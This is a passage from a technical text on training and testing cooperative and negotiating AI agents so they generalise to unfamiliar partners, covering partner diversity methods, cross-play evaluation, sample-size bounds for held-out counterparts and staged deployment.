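A policy that starts with the wrong expectations can still do well if it corrects them quickly. In the original bargaining game it has no chance to, because the encounter ends after one demand. Suppose instead that an encounter has several rounds, each with ten new units, and that the counterpart's threshold stays the same throughout. The average totals over the population are:

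| Rule | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always demand 8 | 9.6 | 32.0 |
| Always demand 5 | 15.0 | 50.0 |
| Start at 8 and go down by one after each refusal | 13.6 | 61.2 |
| Start at 6 and go up by one (to at most 9) until refused, then return to the last accepted demand, or to 5 | 15.4 | 62.8 |

Over ten rounds, both ways of searching for the threshold beat the safe strategy of always demanding 5. Over three rounds, starting at 6 gains only 0.4 over that strategy, and starting at 8 does worse than it because too few rounds remain to recover from early refusals.

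Training with one counterpart does not reward a policy for learning either search. The training counterpart's threshold is always 8, so the policy earns the most by demanding 8 from the first round. The counterpart never refuses that demand, so the policy gets no practice responding to a refusal. This is why learning to infer usually requires varied training. The Overcooked experiments with partners of different speeds are consistent with this: agents that had practised with many partners did much better with new ones than agents that had practised with one.

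*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to work in kitchens where its partner is often out of sight. Part of the agent's network uses what the agent has seen so far to predict where the partner is, what it will do next and what it tends to do in the longer run. With 12 partners it had not met in training, the agent scored an average of 249.0 in an open kitchen, compared with 165.5 for the best alternative. In a kitchen where the two cooks depend on each other for supplies, it had no clear advantage, scoring 25.4 against 24.0. The method still requires many counterparts during training, because the agent learned to make these predictions by practising with a wide range of artificial partners, which the researchers generated from the recorded play of a varied population.

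An agent can also choose among strategies prepared in advance. Johanson and colleagues built a poker player that learned during a 1,000-hand match which of four counter-strategies earned the most. It won more from two unfamiliar competition programs than a near-equilibrium strategy did when the four were restricted Nash responses, but did poorly when they were best responses. A player loses less by trying an unsuitable strategy if that strategy is hard to exploit. Even so, the player needed models of four different programs.

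Knowledge of the game can sometimes replace other counterparts. The agent in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) starts with an equilibrium strategy for a small version of poker and looks for actions that the opponent takes clearly more or less often than the equilibrium predicts. At set points in an 800-hand match, the first after 40 hands, it uses the confirmed differences to compute a restricted response. It then calculates the most any opponent could win against that response, and plays it only if that amount is within a fixed budget. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push its expected loss above the budget.

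Two simpler rules lost chips through bad timing. The cautious rule waited for firm evidence that full exploitation would be profitable. Against 12 opponents with small but widespread weaknesses, it never acted, and it kept losing chips on the hands it used to test them. The other rule played a best response to whatever it had confirmed so far, and lost 0.66 chips per hand against one of these opponents. Across 24 opponents, Li and Huang's agent gained 6.2 times as much as the cautious rule once play had settled, and stayed within its budget of 0.15 chips per hand.

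*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) likewise recommends limiting exploitability in the early rounds, while the model of the opponent is still inaccurate. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that an opponent can also deliberately create a false impression by playing one way at first, then take advantage of the response.

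In the ten-round bargaining game, a counterpart with a threshold of 8 could do this to the policy that starts at 6. If it refused the first demand, every later demand would drop to 5. The counterpart would then receive 45 units in total instead of 21, and the policy would receive 45 instead of 69. Li and Huang's budget would limit such a loss in poker, but it depends on computing the worst case exactly, which is possible only in small games with known rules and not in an open-ended conversation with a customer.

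## Adding counterparts: how many, and how different

A developer who can get more counterparts needs to assume less about them. Their number matters, but so does how the developer chooses them and whether they call for different responses.

### Drawing a sample

The developer has to define the population before sampling from it. For a purchasing agent, the population might be every supplier the firm expects to approach next year, weighted by the number of negotiations. Counterparts drawn at random from that list are exchangeable. Suppliers that volunteer may be unusually patient or well organised, and recruiting more volunteers does not correct for that.

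If the counterparts fall into known types, or *strata*, drawing from each type separately can make a small sample more precise. Suppose that in the bargaining game, counterparts with thresholds of 5, 6 and 7 are public bodies, and those with thresholds of 8 and 9 are private firms. A developer wants to estimate the average return from a demand of 7, whose true value is 4.2. Five random draws from the whole population give a standard error of 1.53. Randomly drawing three public bodies and two private firms reduces it to 1.14, because every private firm accepts 7, so only the public bodies add uncertainty. Without strata, the developer would need nine draws for the same precision.

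Copies of one model are not separate counterparts, even if each has its own name and persona. The formula for effective sample size also applies here, with personas in place of encounters. If a policy's average returns with two personas of the same model have a correlation of 0.5, eight personas count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent counterparts. At that correlation, no number of personas would count as more than two. The correlation would be close to zero only if the model reproduced the full variation in the population.

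A new counterpart usually costs more than another encounter with a familiar one. Let c_new be the cost of finding a counterpart and c_enc the cost of an encounter. Then K counterparts with m encounters each cost K(c_new + m·c_enc), and the variance of the estimated average return is (σ_u² + σ_e²/m)/K. Multiplying the two expressions eliminates K. The value of m that makes the product smallest is therefore the best choice for any budget:

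m = √( (c_new / c_enc) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

Here ρ is again the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between counterparts. If adding a new counterpart takes 20 times the resources of an encounter and ρ is 0.2, m is √(20 × 4), or 8.9. The developer should have about nine encounters with each counterpart before moving on to a new one.

With the same ρ and costs, a budget worth 600 encounters could buy any of these samples:

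| Counterparts | Encounters with each | Total encounters | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 580 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 24.0 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 45.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71.4 |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 66.7 |

With twenty counterparts, the budget covers only about a third as many encounters as with one, but the sample is 14 times as informative. A rough guess at ρ is good enough for choosing the number of encounters per counterpart, because small departures from the best number matter little. This helps because estimating ρ takes several counterparts. In the original bargaining game, where ρ is 1, one encounter with each counterpart is enough.

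This rule is for measuring a policy that has stopped learning. A policy in training may need thousands of encounters to learn to deal with one counterpart. Few real counterparts would tolerate that many, so researchers generate artificial ones.

### Partners from repeated training runs

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced *Fictitious Co-Play* in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent with all 96 copies, which stayed frozen, so the new agent had to adapt to them. The different seeds can produce different conventions, and the earlier copies provide less skilled partners without extra training.

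The earlier versions turned out to be essential. The scores below are average deliveries per episode across five kitchens:

| Test partner | Trained with final versions only | Final versions, varied network designs | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Separately trained agents | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 |

All three pools came from 32 training runs, so the number of runs does not explain the differences. Varying the network designs on top of using all three versions brought no further gain. In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agents also scored higher than agents trained with a model of human play, and people preferred them.

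The last row partly tests a familiar kind of partner, because a third of the training partners were also untrained. Weak partners also lead the learner into situations that skilled ones avoid. In the original game, unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures with new partners, so *OvercookedV2* concludes that the game is not a suitable test of coordination with strangers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing the kitchen better rather than understanding partners better. The same doubt applies to much of the research on generated partners, which relies heavily on Overcooked.

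In Hanabi, where conventions matter more, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reports that going from two training partners to five raised scores with unfamiliar partners by 1.4 to 3.8 points, depending on the method. Going from five to eight helped less. In Overcooked, *ZSC-Eval* (2023) found a clear benefit from larger pools only in kitchens with several recipes. The useful number of partners seems to depend on how many different responses they can call for.

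### The smallest set that covers everyone

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) made this idea exact in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. A *coverage set* contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a *minimum coverage set* if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. The developer then needs one training partner for each policy in the set, however many partners are possible.

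In one of their games, two agents each walk to a corner, and both earn a reward that depends on where they end up:

| | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent at B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent at C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent at D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

If the agents choose their corners independently, the minimum coverage set has four policies, one for each corner. With a partner that goes to A 55% of the time and to each other corner 15% of the time, going to A earns 7.3 on average, and no other corner earns more than 5.4. The best response is the same as for a partner that always goes to A, so adding this partner does not enlarge the set. With a partner that chooses A or B with equal probability, going to A or B earns 5 on average, but going to C or D earns 6, although the partner never goes there.

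Some earlier methods looked for partners that scored well with their own teammates and badly with each other's. In the corner game, this goal favours duplicates. Four partners that go to A, B, C and D earn a total of 36 with their own teammates and 48 across the 12 mismatched pairings. Two copies of the A partner and two of the B partner earn 40 with their own teammates and 40 across the mismatched pairings. The group with duplicates meets both aims better, but it gives an agent no practice with partners that go to C or D.

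Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, L-BRDiv, adds the requirement that each partner do better with its own teammate than with any other partner's teammate by at least a set margin, which duplicates cannot do. Of the three methods compared, only L-BRDiv found all four corners. It produced the best agents in three of the four games tested and did about as well as an older method in the other. However, the researchers generated exactly as many partners as the minimum coverage set required in each game, a number the developer of a customer-service agent would not know.

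A training pool also needs the right proportions of partners as well as the right kinds, and coverage doesn't measure how common each kind is. In the bargaining game with thresholds from 5 to 9, the minimum coverage set is the five demands from 5 to 9. In a one-round encounter, a policy has to make the same demand to everybody, and training with one counterpart of each kind leads to a demand of 5. But if 70% of real counterparts had a threshold of 8 and the rest were evenly divided among the other four, a demand of 8 would earn 6.2 on average, while a demand of 5 would earn 5.

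### Searching for the agent's weaknesses

A developer can keep adding partners that the current agent handles badly, instead of fixing the pool in advance. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) chooses them by *cooperative regret*, the difference between what the best response to a partner would earn with that partner and what the agent earns with it. The method alternates between training a new partner to make this regret large and training the agent with all the partners generated so far.

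The same procedure works in the bargaining game if the generator can produce any threshold from 5 to 9. After training with a threshold of 8, the policy demands 8. It earns nothing from a counterpart with a threshold of 7, where demanding 7 would have earned 7. This regret of 7 is the highest for any threshold, so the generator adds that counterpart, and the policy learns to demand 7. Regret is then highest at a threshold of 6 and, once that counterpart is added, at a threshold of 5. After three additions, the policy demands 5, the best single demand for the population.

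Choosing the counterpart with which the policy earns the least would work less well, because that counterpart might refuse every demand, and no policy can learn anything useful from it. The policy's regret with such a counterpart is zero, since no other policy could have earned more.

Regret has a loophole, though. A partner can create high regret by cooperating perfectly with its own best response and ruining the task with everyone else. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that works well until someone comes too close, then stops for the rest of the episode. A partial remedy is to reward the generated partner for competence as well as regret. With a weight of λ on competence, its return with its best response is at least

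λ/(λ + 1) · R_max + 1/(λ + 1) · R_min

R_max is the highest return any partner can achieve with its best response, and R_min is the lowest return the agent could get with any partner. If R_max is 10 and R_min is 0, a weight of 4 guarantees a return of 8.

The robot cook would pass this test, because the best response to it keeps its distance and never triggers the stop. ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from the situations that arise when the partner plays with the agent. In a small game with an explicit sabotage move, ROTATE's partners almost never chose that move, while partners trained only for regret from the start of play chose it almost every time in over a third of the 341 possible situations.

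Given equal practice, ROTATE had a higher average score than six other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, in five of six tasks. The exception was a kitchen where each cook can work alone. The best weight on training partners' competence depends on the task. In one kitchen, a moderate weight gave the best results with new partners, while higher weights produced training partners that were easier to work with but less useful as preparation for new ones. In a food-gathering game, raising the weight helped throughout.

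### Partners written by a language model

Partners trained from different random seeds do not always differ in useful ways. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) repeated Fictitious Co-Play and found that most of the self-play partners specialised in fetching onions. The agent trained with them almost never put an onion in a pot, and it scored nothing with its least compatible test partner.

In PopGen, a language model describes many ways of playing, such as concentrating on carrying onions to the pot, and selects the best. It then writes a program for each one and checks recordings of the program against the description, while a second model suggests corrections. Finally, an agent trains with these programs as its partners.

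To separate variety from quantity, Teiletche and colleagues kept the pool at eight partners and varied how many were distinct, from one to eight, filling the remaining places with copies. With one or two distinct partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the least compatible partner rose well above zero. Adding the fourth distinct partner raised the average score across all test partners by 34%, and adding more made little difference.

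Four training partners may have been enough because Overcooked has only a few jobs to divide. The first few partner descriptions covered most of them, and a measure of how much the descriptions differed also levelled off at four. The test used only four partners, all scripted, so it might not have shown the benefit of a sixth or eighth training partner. Customers could differ in many more ways than cooks in this game. Results also varied widely between runs. In the main Overcooked comparison, PopGen's average score with the least compatible partner was 31.2, the highest of any method, but the standard deviation across five runs was 44.6.

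### New partners in new kitchens

Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the environment. They trained six partners by self-play across many generated kitchens and kept an early, middle and late version of each. A new agent then trained with these 18 frozen partners while the kitchens kept changing. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does next.

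In the game where both agents must meet at one of two goals, this agent earned about twice as much with new partners and new goal positions as an agent whose training had varied only the environment. In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. This agent earned more with them than the other five did, although four of those had trained in the same kitchens and it had not. People also rated it the most adaptable.

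Its training partners were not unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of a pool from what each partner would do in the same situation:

diversity = H(average of the partners' action probabilities) − average of H(each partner's action probabilities)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and the result is zero if all partners behave alike. Averaged over the standard kitchens, it was 0.299 for their partners, 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play, and 0.336 and 0.429 for two methods designed to increase variety. Their partners varied least by this measure, so the agent's success must have other causes. Changing kitchens may be one cause, and the prediction task may be another, since removing it lowered scores with agents from other runs. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues had already tried combining the two kinds of variety with a standard model, without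 good results.

### Different behaviour, same response

The corner game shows that a measure of behavioural diversity can be a poor guide to whether partners require different responses. Suppose one partner goes to A 70% of the time and to B 30% of the time, while another goes to A 55% of the time and to B 45% of the time. Their diversity is only 0.02 bits, but the agent should go to A with the first, for an average of 7, and to C or D with the second, for 6. A partner that always goes to A and one that goes there 55% of the time, and to each of the other corners 15% of the time, have a diversity of 0.27 bits but require the same response.

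Such differences have misled researchers. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) contrasts a generated pool whose members differed only superficially with one whose members, between them, headed for every rewarded corner. *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind* (Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares generated pools in Overcooked. The most behaviourally diverse pool led to worse coordination with new partners, and pools that helped the agent learn to infer its partner's intentions were more useful.

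To infer anything, the agent needs partners that it can tell apart. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, in *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (2024), therefore distinguish diversity from *specialisation*. They classify each encounter by some feature x, such as the recipe that the team completes, and define three measures:

- *Diversity* is the entropy of x over the whole pool.
- *Specialisation* is minus the average entropy of x for each partner.
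- *Overfitness* is one minus the pool's average success rate with an ideal generalist, an agent that can cooperate in every way the game allows.

Suppose a pool has four partners and the game has four recipes. If each partner always makes the same recipe and no two partners share one, diversity is 2 bits and specialisation is 0, its highest possible value. If every partner makes all four recipes equally often, diversity is still 2 bits but specialisation is −2. The sum of the two measures is the information that a partner's identity gives about the recipe. This is 2 bits in the first pool and zero in the second, so an agent in the second pool has no reason to learn to recognise its partner.

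Charakorn and colleagues found that agents were less robust when their partners in training were unspecialised or overfit. Partners trained to fail with each other's teammates became diverse and specialised, but also overfit. To correct this, the researchers trained new partners to cooperate with the original ones, so that the new partners would learn their specialities without the habits that prevent cooperation with unfamiliar agents. Agents trained with the new partners were more robust.

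### Partners unlike any real one

A pool can also contain partners too incompetent for an agent to learn from. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) compared training on an ordinary pool with two methods that generate a wide range of partners. Both methods did worse than the ordinary pool in a kitchen where the cooks have strictly separate duties. According to the paper, this happened because many of the generated partners were ineffective or uncooperative, so the agent rarely earned a reward to learn from.

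Fictitious Co-Play seems to conflict with this, because its successful training pool included untrained partners. But in a kitchen where one cook can finish a soup alone, an agent can learn to do most of the work itself, so even a useless partner provides good practice. Where neither cook can finish a soup alone, no action the agent takes with that partner is better than any other. A partner is useful for training only if the agent could respond to it better than it currently does, and regret measures this room for improvement.

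Competent partners can still be unrealistic, because self-play finds behaviour that earns a high reward, while people have other preferences. In one Overcooked kitchen, tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so the partners in a self-play pool make only onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a Fictitious Co-Play agent that spoils the plan of a person who wants to cook with tomatoes. More random seeds would not help here, because the reward favours onion soup in every run.

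Generated partners can still capture some human habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people followed a variety of conventions in Overcooked, and that its generated pool included several of them. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds limits on human perception and movement into its partners. These partners behaved similarly to real players but varied less than real players do, and the trained agents have not yet been tested with people. Recordings of a few real counterparts are useful for comparing generated partners with people, even if they are too few for training.

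### When a larger pool is harder to learn from

Even a realistic and varied pool can produce a poor policy, because lessons from different partners can conflict. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains a point for guessing the number and loses one for a wrong guess. Either player can pass, for no points. Bob learns the true number after each round, but each Alice may use a different code.

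Suppose the numbers are random and each letter stands for one number. A Bob who always guesses at random loses 8 points on average. One who always passes scores zero, which is safe with every Alice and easy to learn. A much better strategy is to pass on the first three unfamiliar letters, remember what they meant, and work out the fourth by elimination. It scores about 13, but Bob must learn to remember the code and use it, and passing on a letter raises his score only in later rounds.

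Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with pools of different sizes. As the pool grew, Bob settled on a fixed compromise instead of adapting to each Alice. Their alternative sorts partners into groups, trains a specialist policy for each group, and chooses among the specialists by inferring the current partner's intentions. It did about as well as the single policy with small pools, and better with large ones. To decide which partners belong together, they compare how well two pairs do after swapping partners with how well they do on their own:

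similarity = (total return after swapping) / (total return with original partners)

In the corner game, a pair that meets at A has a similarity of 0 with a pair that meets at B and 12/18, or 0.67, with a pair that meets at C. Two pairs that both meet at A have a similarity of 1 whatever routes they take, so a superficial difference in route does not count as a new kind of partner.

The same difficulty might explain why, in the telephone-sales task, training with a pool of three frozen models produced a worse agent than training with one of them alone. If so, the agent needed more practice, a memory of the current call, or separate specialists, and adding a fourth model would not have helped.

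## Testing a policy before it meets new counterparts

To find out how a policy will do with others, a developer has to let it meet counterparts that played no part in its training. The procedure has five steps:

1. State which counterparts the policy will meet and what counts as failing with one of them. For a purchasing agent, the population might be next year's suppliers, and a failure might be an average return below 3 units over ten negotiations.
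2. Hold out whole counterparts. A policy that demands 8 would get a perfect score on encounters held out from its training counterpart's log, because that counterpart accepts 8 every time.
3. Fix the policy, including its prompt and settings. It may still adapt during an encounter if its rule for adapting stays the same. If the developer changes the policy after seeing the results, the test counterparts have become part of its training.
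4. Let every candidate policy meet every test counterpart, and enter the average returns in a table.
5. Treat each counterpart's average as one observation. To get a margin of error, draw whole counterparts from the table at random, with replacement, recalculate the result, and repeat this several thousand times. Redrawing single encounters would make the margin too small.

### Reading a cross-play table

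Suppose three developers each train a bargaining policy with one counterpart, and the thresholds of these counterparts are 5, 6 and 8. Each policy learns the best response to its own counterpart. When all three policies meet all three counterparts, the returns are:

| Policy | Threshold 5 | Threshold 6 | Threshold 8 | Average with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 5, demands 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
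| Trained with 6, demands 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Trained with 8, demands 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The policies average 6.3 against their training counterparts (the diagonal) and 2.7 against the others. Anyone who saw only the diagonal would choose the policy that demands 8, which earns nothing from the other two counterparts.

The last column is not quite a fair comparison, because each policy faces a different pair. A better test adds counterparts that none of the policies has met. If two such counterparts have thresholds of 7 and 9, demands of 5, 6 and 8 average 5, 6 and 4, so demanding 6 looks best. But over the whole population, demanding 5 earns slightly more than demanding 6, 5.0 against 4.8. Two held-out counterparts are enough to show that demanding 8 is weak, but too few to choose between the other policies.

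### How many counterparts are enough

Suppose the policy either succeeds or fails with each counterpart, and fails with a share p of the population. The probability that K randomly drawn counterparts include no failure is (1 − p)^K. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

| Counterparts tested, none failing | Failing share could be as high as |
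|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 19 | 15% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

One success therefore rules out very little, but a few tests are usually enough to reveal a large problem. For example, a demand of 8 fails with 60% of the bargaining population, so testing it with three random counterparts would produce at least one failure 94% of the time.

The rank argument gives a 95% bound with only 19 counterparts, but that bound applies to a single new counterpart. The figure of 59 is for a claim about the share of the population the policy fails with.

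A strict test also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails with only 1% of counterparts has a 55% chance of getting through 59 without a failure. If the developer allowed one failure, the same policy would pass 76% of the time, but keeping the bound below 5% would take 93 counterparts. The developer has to choose between these tests before seeing any results, because adding counterparts only after a failure gives the policy a second chance that the calculation doesn't account for.

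### Average, tail and worst case

Whether to judge a policy by its average result or its worst results depends on the consequences of failure. In the earlier example, where 70% of counterparts have a threshold of 8 and the rest are evenly divided among 5, 6, 7 and 9, a demand of 8 earns more on average than a demand of 5. But the demand of 8 fails with 22.5% of counterparts, so it earns nothing from the least favourable fifth of the population, while the demand of 5 still earns 5. A firm that can easily replace a lost deal should use the average, but a service that books hospital appointments should use the worst results, because they fall on particular patients.

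A policy's performance with the counterparts it handles worst is harder to measure than its overall average. In a test with 20 counterparts, the average for the worst fifth is based on only four.

The worst case is the lowest return with any counterpart the policy could meet, however rare. Random sampling cannot establish it, since a policy can succeed with 59 sampled counterparts and still fail disastrously with one in every hundred. KataGo was superhuman against ordinary opponents, yet it lost almost every game to a policy trained to beat it. A rule of the game can sometimes guarantee a minimum, as when no threshold can be below 5. Otherwise the developer can search for bad cases, and the worst case is at least as bad as any the search finds.

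### Building counterparts for the test

Real counterparts are often too scarce for tests of this size, so researchers build artificial ones. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates a game from the agents in it. Developers can train in the game as much as they like, but they never have access to the *background population*, a set of bots that appears only in the test. The first version had more than 80 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded this to over 250 in more than 50 games.

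To make a bot, designers specify a behaviour, usually by choosing what to reward, and train the bot to produce it. For example, in a game where players harvest berries but also have to clean a river, one bot cleans only if others are cleaning. After training, the designers run each bot with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it does not behave as intended.

The scenarios also vary in how many of the players are unfamiliar. In *visitor mode*, the agents under test are outnumbered by the bots, and in *resident mode* they are the majority. Another type of scenario contains only copies of a single policy. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

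The tests exposed weaknesses that were not visible in training. In two coordination games, some agents trained to maximise the group's average reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own, but did worse with the bots. This was because they had practised only with cooperative partners, so bots that did not cooperate could exploit them.

An average over scenarios can hide such failures. *Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six training methods in Melting Pot, scoring the worst method in each scenario 0 and the best 1. In a coin-collecting game, a method that pairs agents with stored versions of their past policies scored 0.88, 0.81, 0.72, 0.09 and 0.80 in five scenarios. Its average of 0.66 does not show that it was close to the worst of the six in one of them.

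*ZSC-Eval* automates more of the choice of test partners. It trains each candidate partner on the game's ordinary reward plus bonuses or penalties for particular events, such as picking up a plate. The ordinary reward discourages sabotage. A second agent, which receives only the ordinary reward, trains alongside the candidate and serves as an approximate best response to it.

The toolkit then looks for a set of partners whose best responses differ. It counts the events in each best response's play, writes the counts as a vector θ_i, and builds a matrix K from their products:

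K_ij = θ_i · θ_j

The toolkit uses repeated sampling to search for the set of partners with the largest determinant of K. In the corner game, each best response could be described by the corner it goes to. The determinant would then be 0 if two partners had the same best-response corner, because two rows of K would be identical, and 1 if four partners had four different ones. The toolkit also adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

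The score for each partner is the policy's return divided by the best response's return with that partner. In the bargaining game, a demand of 5 scores 5/5 = 1 with a partner whose threshold is 5, and 5/8 = 0.63 with one whose threshold is 8. This division keeps a weak partner from lowering the score when no policy could have done better.

*ZSC-Eval* combines the scores by averaging only the middle half of them, which makes the result more stable but leaves out the lowest and highest scores. With 20 bargaining counterparts, four at each threshold from 5 to 9, a demand of 6 would score 0.76 and a demand of 5 would score 0.72, even though the demand of 6 fails completely with four of the 20. An ordinary average reverses the order, giving 0.65 for the demand of 6 and 0.75 for the demand of 5.

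### A contest for language-model agents

Language models make similar tests possible in conversation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so the teams competed on the code around it. The agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, agreed on a pub with friends and negotiated an alliance between villages. For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final versions in 14 held-out scenarios.

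The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores possible in each scenario. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline agent. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to those scenarios. The settings changed along with the other characters, so unfamiliar counterparts may account for only part of the drop. The model was also small and old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current agents cooperate.

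The five highest-ranked agents then played a final against one another and the baseline. The fourth-ranked agent won, and the first-round leader came last of the six, behind the baseline, which had originally ranked 16th. The original ratings were close, and implied that the leader would beat the eventual winner only about 53% of the time, so chance may explain some of the reversal. But the counterparts had also changed from characters written by the organisers to other contestants' agents, and the best agent with one group may not be the best with the other.

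### Searching for weaknesses

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, present a search method called MADRID and apply it to TiZero, a program that learned simulated 11-a-side football in 45 days of large-scale training. MADRID varies where the players and the ball start, and pairs each position with one of 51 reference policies. These are 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple built-in bots.

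The search looks for positions where TiZero has high regret, estimated as

V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the average result for the first team named, counting 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither side scores within a short period. For each reference policy, MADRID stores one position for each of 160 areas of the pitch where the ball can start. It repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and ball slightly at random, and estimates the new position's regret from four repetitions. The new position replaces the one stored for its area if its regret is higher.

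In random positions, TiZero was slightly better on average than the reference policies. In about 90% of the positions the search found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. In one position, three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them and scored.

The 90% describes positions that the search selected because TiZero did badly in them, so it does not show how often TiZero would fail in ordinary matches. The search also exaggerates the regret by keeping the highest of many estimates, each based on four repetitions, so the developer should replay the worst cases before acting on them. Because MADRID did not train new opponents, it could miss weaknesses that only an unfamiliar style of play would expose. For a negotiating agent, a similar search could vary the deadline,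 the opening offer and the counterpart's instructions.

### What held-out tests can miss

Test counterparts may be new to the policy but come from the same source as its training counterparts. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (October 2026) measures how much this matters. In its game, two partners land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The researchers trained main-engine agents with four families of partner, using ten training runs for each. They then tested every agent with 15 new partners from each family:

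| Partners in training | New partners, same family | New partners, other families | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like limits on reaction and perception | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 (+23.1 to +125.3) |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 (−58.3 to −15.8) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 (−70.7 to −28.9) |
| Partner that learned alongside the agent | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 (−51.1 to +5.5) |

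A test with new partners from the familiar family would have missed the losses of 35 to 48 points in the second and third rows. The gain in the first row does not show that its method is best, because that method's partners were the hardest for every agent. When tested with the same unfamiliar partners, its agents did about as well as those from population-based training and Fictitious Co-Play. The equivalent precaution for a language-model agent is to test it with counterparts from different developers, and preferably with people too.

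A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. A policy that fails with 5% of counterparts has a 4.8% chance of passing a test with 59 counterparts. If a developer tests 20 such policies and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Adjusting a single policy after each test has a similar effect, and daily feedback gave the Concordia teams many chances to do this. A developer therefore needs one set of counterparts for development and another for a single final test.

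The remaining doubt is whether results with artificial counterparts predict results with people. *ZSC-Eval* compared how people and several sets of test partners ranked five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by *ZSC-Eval* | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model imitating people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
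| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the method that ranked first with self-play partners ranked fourth with people. The choice of test partners therefore matters, but with only five methods, a correlation of 0.90 is not statistically significant. Some agreement between the rankings was also likely because ordinary self-play came last in all of them.

Suh and colleagues propose testing with unfamiliar simulators as a practical substitute for testing with people, because in their experiments both favoured the same assistant. The spacecraft study will compare its rankings with results from 100 human participants, but has not yet done so.

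### Introducing the policy in stages

Even a policy that has succeeded with 59 counterparts could fail with nearly 5% of the population, or almost 50 of a firm's 1,000 suppliers. The firm can start with small contracts for 100 suppliers chosen at random, which would limit the expected number of failures to about five. If the policy stays the same and succeeds with all 100, the 159 successes lower the upper limit on the share of suppliers it would fail with to 1.9%.

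The firm should monitor results by counterpart, since totals can mislead. Suppose the policy demands 8 from 100 suppliers with the original mix of thresholds. On average, 40 accept and 60 refuse. If those 60 leave, the remaining 40 all accept the following year, and the success rate rises from 40% to 100% without any improvement in the policy. The firm can avoid this error by recording its first encounter with every supplier, including those that never return.

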